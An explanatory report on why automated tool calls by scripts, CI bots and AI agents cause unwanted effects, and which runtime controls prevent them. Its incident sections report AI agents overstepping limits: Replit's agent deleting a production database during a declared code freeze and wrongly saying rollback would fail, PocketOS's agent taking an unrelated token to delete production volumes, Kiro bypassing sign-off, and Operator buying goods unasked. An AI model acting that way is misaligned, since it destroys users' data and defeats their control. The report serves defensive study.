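# How automated tool calls go wrong, and which failures runtime controls can prevent

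## Tool calls and the programs that make them

A tool call is a request from a program to a command, an API or a service. It consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values that specify what the tool should work on. The line `rm old-build.zip` in a script is a tool call, and so is a web shop's request to a payment provider to collect 40 euros. Some calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, meaning they change something outside the calling program, for example by deleting a database row or sending an email.

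A caller is the program that issues a tool call. For a long time most callers were scripts, files of commands that someone writes once and runs many times. Software teams later added continuous-integration (CI) bots, which build, test and publish code whenever someone changes it. AI agents are the newest kind. In an agent, a language model picks a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished a task. Callers differ a great deal in how they arrive at a call, but the calls look much the same, and so do many of the accidents. Engineers therefore try to prevent the accidents by intervening between the caller and the tool, where every call has to pass. It is less clear how many accidents they can stop there without knowing anything about the caller.

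Suppose a software company has just finished version 3.2 of its product, and customer C-1047 has agreed to pay 1,200 euros when it ships. The company's release job makes two tool calls: `post_announcement` publishes a message on a public channel, and `charge_customer` collects the money through a payment provider.

### One call from proposal to return

The caller first proposes the charge by producing the tool's name and the arguments, which here are customer `C-1047`, amount `1200` and currency `EUR`. No money has moved yet. AI agents separate proposing from acting by design. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model never calls a tool directly. It emits structured output, often in the data format JSON. An ordinary deterministic program around the model, called the harness, reads that output, contacts the tool and runs the model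 again with the reply added to its input. Bad arguments arise at the proposal stage, when the caller fills in a value that the tool cannot accept or, worse, an acceptable value that names the wrong customer or amount.

Software next checks the call's arguments against the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of the parameters and the values they may take. A call that requests a charge without giving an amount fails this check.

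The permission check determines whether this caller may make this call. Software on the caller's side can look up whether the release job may use `charge_customer` and, if not, block the call before it leaves the machine.

The caller then dispatches the call to the tool, usually over a network. It can drop the proposal at any point before dispatch, but afterwards it may be unable to stop the action it started. When the request arrives, the payment provider does its own permission check. It finds the account that the request's key belongs to and refuses the charge if that account isn't allowed to create one.

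The effect is the change the call makes, in this case moving 1,200 euros out of the customer's account. Harmful side effects arise at this stage, when a call with acceptable arguments and full permission does damage, as this one would if the team had withdrawn version 3.2 an hour earlier. The effect can also go beyond what the tool's description mentions. Adam and colleagues describe a file-writing tool whose description mentions only the writing, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a metrics module. Even this may leak private data for someone working on closed-source code.

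The provider then replies with either a charge number or an error message. If the connection drops after the provider has taken the money but before the reply arrives, the caller gets a timeout and cannot tell whether the provider received the request. Uncontrolled retries occur when the caller responds to an error or a missing reply by resending the call without a limit.

Last, the reply returns to whatever decides the next step. In a script, the shell that runs the commands receives an exit code, a number that is zero for success. In an agent, the harness adds the reply to the model's input. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a scheme for developers who use its Claude models, in which each proposed call has an identifier so that the application can match the result to it, and a field named `is_error` marks a failure. Output leakage occurs at this stage or at dispatch, when a log,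 a public message or an argument exposes data to a reader who isn't authorized to see it.

### What a tool declares about itself

The schema for `charge_customer` might require a string for the customer, a whole number above zero for the amount, and one of a few currency codes. Many tools for AI agents publish their schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. A client, usually part of the harness, sends an MCP server a `tools/list` request to get the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools, and a `tools/call` request to use one. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, requires every tool to have an input schema and every server to validate its inputs. Output schemas are optional.

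A tool's author doesn't have to write a strict schema. A schema containing only `"type": "object"` is valid and accepts any set of arguments. Even a strict schema checks only the form of the arguments. OpenAI's `strict` setting guarantees that the arguments a model generates fit the supplied schema, but a schema that requires a positive whole number accepts `12000` even when the correct value is `1200`.

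A schema also leaves out what the call does to the world. For that MCP has annotations, optional labels that a server attaches to a tool. Four of them are yes-or-no hints, which the schema reference of the Model Context Protocol defines:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things. The default is true.
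- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does and a memory tool does not. The default is true.

A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as unsafe to call twice and possibly destructive.

Whether the release job's two calls are destructive depends on the definition. One adds a message and the other a payment, and neither deletes anything, so a server's author could label both tools non-destructive in good faith. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort tools into pure, read, write and destructive. They class any change that nobody can take back as destructive, including a payment or a sent email that the recipients have read. By that standard both calls are destructive. They treat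 idempotence as a separate property, since an agent that cancels an order twice leaves it cancelled, while one that sends an email twice has sent two.

The hints are advisory and "aren't enforcement", as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in a March post. A server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so under the specification, clients should distrust the hints unless they trust the server. A hint from a trusted server can help a client decide whether to ask the user for confirmation or retry after a failure. For guarantees, such as that a tool cannot send data out, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited environment. The model may not even receive the hints. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first models they trained had been working only from each tool's name, description and parameters.

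A tool contract is everything a tool's schema, annotations and documentation specify about its inputs, outputs, effects and behaviour when a caller repeats a call.

### Three callers for the same job

A shell script, a CI bot and an AI agent could each run the release job and send the payment provider the same request. The three programs differ in what happens before the request and after the reply.

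| | Shell script | CI bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the sequence of calls | The author, in the script | The author, in a workflow file that an event starts | The model, step by step during the run |
| Where arguments come from | The script, the command line, output of earlier commands | The workflow file, the event, outputs of earlier steps | Text that the model generates from the task and earlier replies |
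| What happens on error | The shell goes on to the next line by default | The job normally stops | The harness returns the error and the model picks the next step |
| Whose credentials | Usually those of the person who runs it | A token for the job, plus secrets that the owners have stored | Those that the harness holds, often the user's |

By default, a shell script keeps running after a command fails, which is a problem for the release job. Suppose the script charges the customer and then posts the announcement. If the charge fails but the announcement goes out, the whole job counts as a success, because the script returns the exit code of its last command. The `-e` flag prevents this by making the script exit as soon as any command fails, as Waylon Walker explains in a blog post on CI scripts.

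On the code-hosting service GitHub, the CI bot follows a workflow, a file in the repository that lists the steps and the event that starts them. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the event can be activity in the repository, a scheduled time or something that happens outside GitHub. The release job might start when a version tag is created. The event also supplies some of the arguments, such as a branch name or a commit message, so people who never edited the workflow file can influence what the workflow does.

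GitHub turns on `-e` by default, so a failed command ends its step and fails the job, unless the author has set `continue-on-error` for that step. In a pipeline, where one command feeds its output into the next, the failure of an early command can still go unnoticed, because GitHub adds `pipefail`, the option that catches this, only when the author names bash as the shell.

An agent starts from a task ("announce version 3.2 and bill the customer") and a list of tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs, and the model determines when and how to call them. In the flow OpenAI documents, the application sends the model the task and the tools, receives a call, executes it, and sends the output back to the model for an answer. For the release task, an agent might first look up the customer,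 read `C-1047` in the reply and copy it into the charge. If the lookup returns two firms with similar names, the model has to choose between them, because no code determines the choice in advance.

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, where the request itself is faulty (for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist), from tool execution errors, which come back as ordinary results with `isError` set to true and text explaining the problem. It recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. If the agent writes the amount as `€1,200` and the provider requires a plain number, the second attempt may well succeed without human help. A model that can retry in this way can also respond to a refusal by trying a different tool, or arguments that nobody foresaw.

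One caller can also start another. A CI workflow can start an agent, and an agent with shell access can write and run a script.

### Credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a program sends with a request to show which account it is acting for. The service looks up what that account may do. The credential does not show why the caller is making the request, or whether a person, a script or a model came up with it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should also send their name and version with each request, but servers should not rely on these for security decisions, because clients report them and the protocol does not verify them.

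A CI job's GitHub token can be narrowly limited, but those limits don't apply to other services the job uses. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job finishes. The workflow's author can limit it further by granting read, write or no access to each area, such as code, issues or packages. If the workflow file sets any of these permissions, GitHub sets the rest to none. The payment provider doesn't accept this token, so the job needs a second credential to make the charge. This is a payment key that the company has stored as a secret, and only the provider's settings limit what it can do. A key that is allowed to create charges can often create them for any customer and any amount.

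An agent's harness can hold the credentials and attach them when it dispatches a call, so they never appear in the model's input. If the credentials are the user's own, the agent can do whatever the user can do through those tools. MCP treats credentials as part of each request rather than of a lasting connection, and a server may limit its tool list to what they permit. For example, the list might omit `charge_customer` for an agent whose key covers only posting.

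### Where a control layer can stand

A control layer is code between the caller and the tool that can check, change, delay, refuse or record a call. It can run in several places, and the information available to it depends on where it runs.

The harness or, for a script, a wrapper around the command is the layer closest to the caller. Code there has the full arguments, can keep a history of the run, and can act before anything leaves the machine. Adam and colleagues put their policy engine here, in the client program, where it allows, denies or restricts each call the model requests. The reply passes through the same place, so the control layer can validate and log it before the model reads it.

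A company with many callers may prefer a gateway, a server that all their calls pass through. According to the release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026), requests sent over the web protocol HTTP in the July 2026 revision of MCP name their method and tool in the headers, the fields that precede the body. A gateway can therefore enforce a rule such as "the release bot may not use `charge_customer`" without parsing the body. To enforce a rule against charges above 2,000 euros, it also needs the amount, which it can read in the body, or in a further header if the tool's author has arranged for one. The specification permits such headers for whole numbers, strings and booleans, but advises against them for passwords and personal data because intermediaries can read them. It also defines an error for servers to return when they reject a request whose headers and body disagree, so a caller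 cannot present one tool name to the gateway and another to the server.

The remaining place for controls is the tool itself. The specification requires servers to control access, limit the rate of calls, and validate inputs. Adam and colleagues also propose small sandboxes inside the tool's code, each around a single operation such as a file write. Because the exact target is known when the operation is about to run, the sandbox can allow a write to the project folder but block one to a system file. An automated analysis of the tool's code lists its effects for the policy engine on the client, which would reveal the hidden metrics message in their example before the first call. However, these measures depend on the tool's developer, and the company that runs the release job does not write the payment provider's code.

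## Unsafe side effects: permitted calls that do harm

An unsafe side effect is a change that the responsible person did not want, made by a call that the system allowed. The responsible person is whoever has the right to decide about the thing that changed, such as the owner of a database or the customer whose card pays for an order. The system allows a call if it passes every check in place at the time. The credential is valid, the arguments are acceptable and the tool works as its developers built it.

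A permitted call can do harm in four ways. One is that the caller's credentials permit an action it has no authority to take. For example, a manager might ask an agent to draft the announcement of version 3.2, and the agent publishes it without being asked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

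Sometimes the caller has far more authority than its task requires. The release job's payment key, for example, can charge any customer any amount. The excess authority does no harm until a bug or a bad decision leads the caller to use it. In another case that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took an AWS cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

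A tool call can also take the right action in the wrong environment. Software companies usually have a production environment, which serves real customers, and separate staging or development environments for testing. A rehearsal of the release job is supposed to make a charge, but if someone has left the live payment key in the configuration, it takes real money. Finally, a command that looks harmless can have an effect that the person running it doesn't expect. For example, posting the announcement might also email every subscriber. Many accidents combine two or three of these problems.

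Whether a harmful change counts as an unsafe side effect depends on what change the user intended at the time of the call. Suppose an agent deletes last year's customer table at a user's request, and a week later the tax office asks for the figures. She regrets the deletion, but it was not an unsafe side effect, because she wanted it when she asked for it. An undo function would help her, but a permission rule would not, since she had permission and meant to use it. If the command had also deleted the backups, or if she had thought she was working on a staging copy, her own request would have caused a change she never wanted, and that would be an unsafe side effect.

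Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition that leads to the same verdict on the regretful user. They call an action *op* overeager if

*op* ∉ *A*, and *op* either changes the environment or reads from a listed sensitive location,

where *A* is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. The deletion she asked for is in *A*, and her regret doesn't remove it. The difficulty is in "implicitly". In one of their scenarios a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the production credentials. Qu and colleagues count only the trash as authorized. Their definition also covers reading secrets, which changes nothing, and it presupposes a prompt, which a scheduled clean-up job doesn't have.

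A control layer can only compare a call with rules people wrote beforehand, not with what somebody wanted. So for each accident, it helps to ask which credential, shared environment or missing limit let the call through.

### DynamoDB, October 2025

The failure of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, involved no language model. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates its name into the IP addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep its DNS records up to date. The DNS Planner regularly writes plans that specify which load balancers should receive traffic for each of the service's endpoints (public addresses). The DNS Enactor applies these plans, and three copies of it run independently so that the system survives the loss of one.

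Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the previous one, but it never repeated the check. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan to every endpoint and began its clean-up, which deletes plans many generations old. At that moment, the slow Enactor reached the endpoint for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now active, and this removed every IP address for the endpoint. The system was left in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

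The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. AWS had restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, but failures in other services that depend on DynamoDB continued until the following afternoon.

The programs had made only calls they were meant to make. Enactors have to replace DNS records, and the clean-up has to delete old plans. According to AWS, nothing checked whether a plan was still in use before it was deleted, and nothing prevented a major endpoint from being left with no addresses. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on.

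Another automatic safeguard did damage later that morning. AWS's Network Load Balancer service removes machines that fail a health check. Sound new machines were failing the check because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. The automation removed them, put them back when the next check succeeded, and in some cases took capacity for a whole data-center zone out of service. Engineers disabled the automatic failover at 9:36 am.

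### GitHub's test run, November 2010

An engineer at GitHub was upgrading the company's continuous-integration setup when a configuration error made the test suite run against production. Because the suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run to give each test a known starting state, it destroyed the whole site's live database.

According to GitHub's *Today's Outage*, the company restored the data from its latest backup, but at first left out the large user activity table to save time. It warned that changes made since the backup might be lost. The job ran in the wrong environment and had a hidden effect, since few people would expect "run the tests" to mean "delete the database". GitHub did not report which login the job used, but it identified the connection that made the accident possible and planned to make production machines unreachable from the test machine.

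### Replit, July 2025

Replit offers an AI agent that builds and hosts apps from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the production database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

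The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Nothing in Replit's system at the time could have enforced it, as SaaStr complained. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. Whatever happened in the model, breaking the freeze alone would not have caused Lemkin to lose his live data. The agent's development access also reached the live records, because the app used a single database for both development and real use, which he had not realized.

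Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack reported that Replit had backups with a one-click restore, and that its staff began separating development and production databases that weekend.

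### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. The latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

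The decisive credential was a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, not knowing that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, and a single project or environment, as well as a separate scheme for outside apps. Crane's token had account scope, the broadest, and Abdelwahab concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice of scope obvious. Even a project token might not have prevented the deletion, because Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit one to domain operations. If the domains belonged to production, a token for managing them would have needed access to production.

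Railway's API also deleted data immediately, while deletions made on its dashboard took effect after 48 hours. Another customer had lost a database earlier that month, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window did not apply to the API. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the window now covers API deletions too.

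Crane posted his account about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

Crane also asked the agent why it had made the call. Its reply listed the safety rules it had broken and included a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call. The rules are better documented, since Crane found them consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his project's settings, but they had not stopped the request.

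### Counting the accidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 92 are safety failures with no adversary involved, and in 87 of the 92 a real person or organization suffered harm. Many of the 92 have little to do with tool calls. The registry counts 44 that concern non-generative systems, nearly all of them physical machines, and only 38 that concern generative systems that acted themselves. Of those 38, 34 involved harm.

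The 87 out of 92 can't be read as the share of such failures that do harm, because harmless ones, such as an agent deleting an empty table, are unlikely to get into a registry. The registry also can't give a failure rate, since it doesn't include the number of agents in use or of tasks they carried out. Its contents depend heavily on who publishes, and the largest block of records comes from one independent research site. Nor can it show which controls are effective, because people seldom report controls that worked, and for 390 of the records the sources don't describe how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

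They recommend using the registry to find gaps in safety tests. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, contain an attacker's instruction, and none resembles the Replit or PocketOS deletions.

Controlled experiments have a known number of attempts. Qu and colleagues ran four coding agents with six models on 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs, and recorded overeager actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on their work, found such actions in 19.51% of runs across four agents and five models. Both teams built traps into their scenarios, and Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a reckless scripted agent would set off more traps than a cautious one. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing agents, but they don't predict how often an agent will do damage in real use.

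With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Qu and colleagues measured a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and 27.7% in the more permissive Claude Code. The caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks (74.8% against 69.9%), though its figures leave out runs that timed out. On 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the user consented to raised the rate from between 0 and 3.9% to between 15.8 and 21.1%, depending on the model. For one of the models, the effect shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks.

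### Separate environments

Three controls address the causes of these four accidents, but none of them would have prevented all four.

| Accident | Separate environments | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit on one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | No, the automation has to work on production | No, its task was to edit these records | Yes, by refusing to empty an endpoint |
| GitHub | Yes | Yes, with a login valid only for the test database | Yes, by refusing to drop a live database |
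| Replit | Yes | Partly, since development on a shared database needs write access | Yes, with a cap on deleted records |
| PocketOS | Only if no credential worked in both | Yes | Only if the limit measured what the volume held |

Separation between test and production has to include the network and the credentials. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment but had access to a token that worked in production. GitHub's plan to cut the network connection between the two is stronger, because a wrong setting on the test machine then causes an error instead of damage. Replit now gives each published app its own production database and carries over changes to the database's structure when a user publishes a new version.

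Keeping separate databases is inconvenient, and some users work around it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "honestly a little annoying" during active development. Another suggests connecting the production app to the development database, which would restore the arrangement that led to Lemkin's data loss. Separate copies also diverge, so a change that works in development can still fail on real data.

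Separating parts of a production system can limit the damage from an accident, though it can't prevent the accident. AWS runs its regions separately, so customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables outside Northern Virginia could still use them during the outage, although the copies in Northern Virginia fell behind.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a caller should have only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and how much authority it can pass on to another agent. In the release job, the agent would have only two tools. It could make the charge only after version 3.2 had shipped,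 only to customer C-1047, and only up to 1,200 euros. The reply would leave out the customer's card details, and a helper agent that proofreads the announcement could not charge anyone.

Few real systems limit permissions to what each task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows declared no permissions. In that case, the job's token gets the repository's default permissions, which can include write access to most areas.

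Declaring permissions for a job can still give some steps more access than they need, because every step in the job shares them. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a three-step job that checks the formatting of documents. One step needs write access to post its findings on a proposed code change. The step before it only lists the changed files, but it gets the same access and could approve the change. Among 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, Moazen and colleagues found 46.3% overprivileged in this sense.

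Their system, Granite, gives each step a token that only identifies it, instead of the real one. A separate controller adds the real token to requests that the step's policy permits. This removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had held it and made steps 7.9% slower on average. All the jobs they tested worked as before, except one that Granite blocks by design. The controller decides from the request and the step's identity, so it would work the same way if a model had written the request. But Granite handles only GitHub's own token, so it would not restrict the release job's payment key. A step can also still misuse a permission that it needs.

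A task doesn't always have a single least-privilege set of permissions, because two sets can each be enough for it without either containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found more than one least-privilege set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and for about 30 to 33% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its customers' data. The competing sets always allowed different operations, so somebody has to decide which set's extra operations are less dangerous. Microsoft's privilege levels are little help, since they assign the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

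It is also hard to know in advance what an agent's task will require. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops and asks for more, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users are likely to approve broad increases to get on with the work. A developer may instead give the agent broad permissions from the start, but the agent may use them unnecessarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a powerful tool where a weaker one would do, and tries to correct this with security instructions and further training. A control layer can leave the powerful tool off the agent's list of tools, though this may block the occasional task that needs it.

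Short lifetimes protect against forgotten credentials. A personal access token, which a user creates by hand, lasts a long time and covers several repositories, unlike GitHub's job token. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he set up his domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk.

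However, a program with short-lived credentials depends on the service that renews them. During the DynamoDB outage, machines in Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, could not refresh their expiring credentials, so the automation tried to replace the machines. AWS could not launch new ones at the time, and some customers' clusters stayed unavailable until the next day.

### Limits on how much one call may change

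A limit on the size of a change works even when the caller is authorized to make it. After the outage, AWS said it was adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The automation can still remove a few bad machines, but a faulty health check can no longer remove all of the service's capacity. If a whole zone really fails, the limit will presumably leave some broken machines in use for longer.

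The limit has to measure the right quantity. A cap of 100 deleted records would have stopped an attempt to clear Lemkin's database in one command, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted a single volume and the request contained only its ID. A useful rule would have needed to check whether a running service was using the volume, how much data it held and whether the backups were on it. Only Railway had all of that information, so a control layer on Crane's side would have had to query Railway before every deletion or block volume deletions entirely.

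A cap of 100 records per call still lets an agent delete 1,206 records in thirteen calls, so the cap should also cover total deletions over a period of time. That would block some legitimate bulk work. A yearly job that removes half a million expired records would need an exception, and someone has to keep every exception narrow. GitHub's test suite had to drop a complete database before each run, and a limit that allowed this would have needed a way to distinguish the test database from the live one.

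## Irreversible effects: preview, approval and undo

Narrow credentials and caps on each change make harmful calls rarer, but some will still get through. The damage then depends on whether anyone can undo the effect.

An effect is reversible if a later action can restore exactly what was there before. A programmer who overwrites a file under version control can get the old text back because the system has a copy. An effect is compensable if a later action can make up for it but not erase it. If the release job charges customer C-1047 by mistake, a refund returns the 1,200 euros, but the customer's statement shows both entries and the company may still owe the provider a fee. An effect is irreversible if no later action can make up for it. For example, once people have read an email, sending a correction doesn't make up for the original.

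Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn these classes into a score. Someone who knows the tools writes down, for each one that changes something, which other tool undoes the change and at what cost. Each step of the undo plan then gets the score

φ = *w* × (1 − *loss*)

where *w* is the writer's confidence in the entry and *loss* is a weight for whatever the undo leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. An exact undo has no loss, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole plan scores as low as its worst step. With *w* = 0.95 and *loss* = 0.1, a charge that the company can refund scores 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80 that Kang and colleagues use. If the plan also includes an email, the score drops to 0.

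The command alone doesn't determine whether an action can be reversed. Deleting a database is reversible if a recent backup exists, somebody has checked that it restores, and the caller's credentials can't delete it too. At PocketOS, the backups the company could reach were on the volume the agent deleted. Work in version control can also become unrecoverable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and also recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. Removing the passwords means discarding old commits (saved versions) that no branch points to. The colleagues' work is also in such commits, so an agent that discards them before recovering the work destroys it permanently.

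### Dry runs and stale previews

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would change without changing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. The tool's author has to build this mode and keep it consistent with the real one, and many remote services don't offer it. The preview also has to show the consequences. A preview that gave only a volume's ID would not have shown anyone at PocketOS that the volume held the production database.

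An accurate preview can become outdated before the command runs. Suppose a dry run lists twelve old builds, a colleague then saves a file in the same folder, and the real command deletes thirteen files. The slow DNS Enactor at AWS failed in a similar way because it relied on a check it had done too early. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that lists pending changes in a manifest before carrying them out. The system applies the file changes only if the manifest still matches the prepared files.

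Locking a record during each call isn't enough to prevent conflicting changes, because the record is unlocked again while the caller plans its next step. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four agents work on the same shop order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. With a lock around each call, the agents made an average of 4.9 conflicting changes per run, about as many as with no protection. Atomix cancels a set of changes if anything the agent read beforehand has since changed, and it allowed no conflicts in 100 runs.

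### Staged execution

A control layer can also let a caller work normally but hold back the effects. When an agent running under Cordon writes or deletes a file, the change goes into a shadow copy of the workspace, and the agent's later commands run on that copy. Messages and requests to outside services go into an outbox. Cordon then checks all the pending changes together, and either applies the file changes and sends what is in the outbox or discards everything.

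This provides a kind of dry run for tools that lack one. In one test, an agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to a security-sensitive configuration file. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, detected which file had changed and blocked the change. In another test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

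Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows of this sort, and an unprotected agent caused the harm in all of them. Their versions of existing defenses, such as rules for single tools and filters on output, stopped the harm in 14 workflows and detected it too late in another 5. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it may do worse on accidents that nobody anticipated. Cordon didn't reduce success on the ordinary tasks they tried from two public benchmarks.

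Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well different methods hold back an email when a workflow aborts. The workflow was supposed to send the email at the end, but they made it abort for one of five reasons, including a failed tool, a timeout and outdated information. They counted the emails that were sent anyway.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing completed steps after a failure (a saga) | 400 |
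| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All of these methods also delivered the 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older techniques likewise sent no emails by mistake once programmers had adapted them to the email tool, but this took 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result when the tool was misclassified matters more in practice, because a person has to classify each tool and a single wrong label disables the protection.

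Staging has other limits. While a call waits in the outbox, Atomix gives the agent a placeholder reply. The agent can continue without knowing whether an email has arrived, but it can't continue if its next step needs the reference number of a charge that hasn't been made yet. Cordon copies the workspace before it runs a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects. Neither system can hold back an effect that reaches the outside world by a route it doesn't control.

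The release itself can fail halfway. If the release job's announcement and charge are both in the outbox, the control layer has to send them one after the other, and the payment provider may refuse the charge after the announcement has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can prevent this, because the services themselves would have to support a joint commit. The job can at least make the charge first, since the company can refund a charge but can't undo an announcement people have already read.

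### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data or marks it for removal, and destroys it only after a waiting period. This protects against scripts and agents alike because the caller doesn't have to cooperate. Only the service's operator can provide the delay, and it has to apply to every way of deleting the data. Railway's 48-hour window did not do so at the time of the PocketOS deletion.

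The undo window must be longer than the time people take to notice a loss. Two days is probably enough for a live database, but not for an archive that someone opens once a quarter. The operator pays for storage during the window, and a company legally required to erase a customer's data may need a way to skip the wait. If an agent's credentials also allow it to do this, the window no longer protects the data from the agent.

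### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment, and a rollback restores that state. AgentRewind takes a snapshot of an agent's working folder and conversation at each decision the model makes. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point it chooses and keep a short note on what went wrong.

In one task, an agent had to repair an image library while preserving six deliberately broken test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. Without rollback, the agent later made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With rollback, it made the same mistake, returned to just before it, and completed the task.

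Zhuang and colleagues found that task success rose from 62.2% to 87.8% when both the conversation and the files were rewound, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks that they had assembled. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When they rewound the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding, presumably because the agent's memory no longer matched its files. These figures count completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

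AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, extend rollback to a remote database that has no snapshots of its own. Their system replaces each change to the database with a single transaction of three steps:

1. Save the rows that the change will affect.
2. Make the change.
3. Record which rows it touched.

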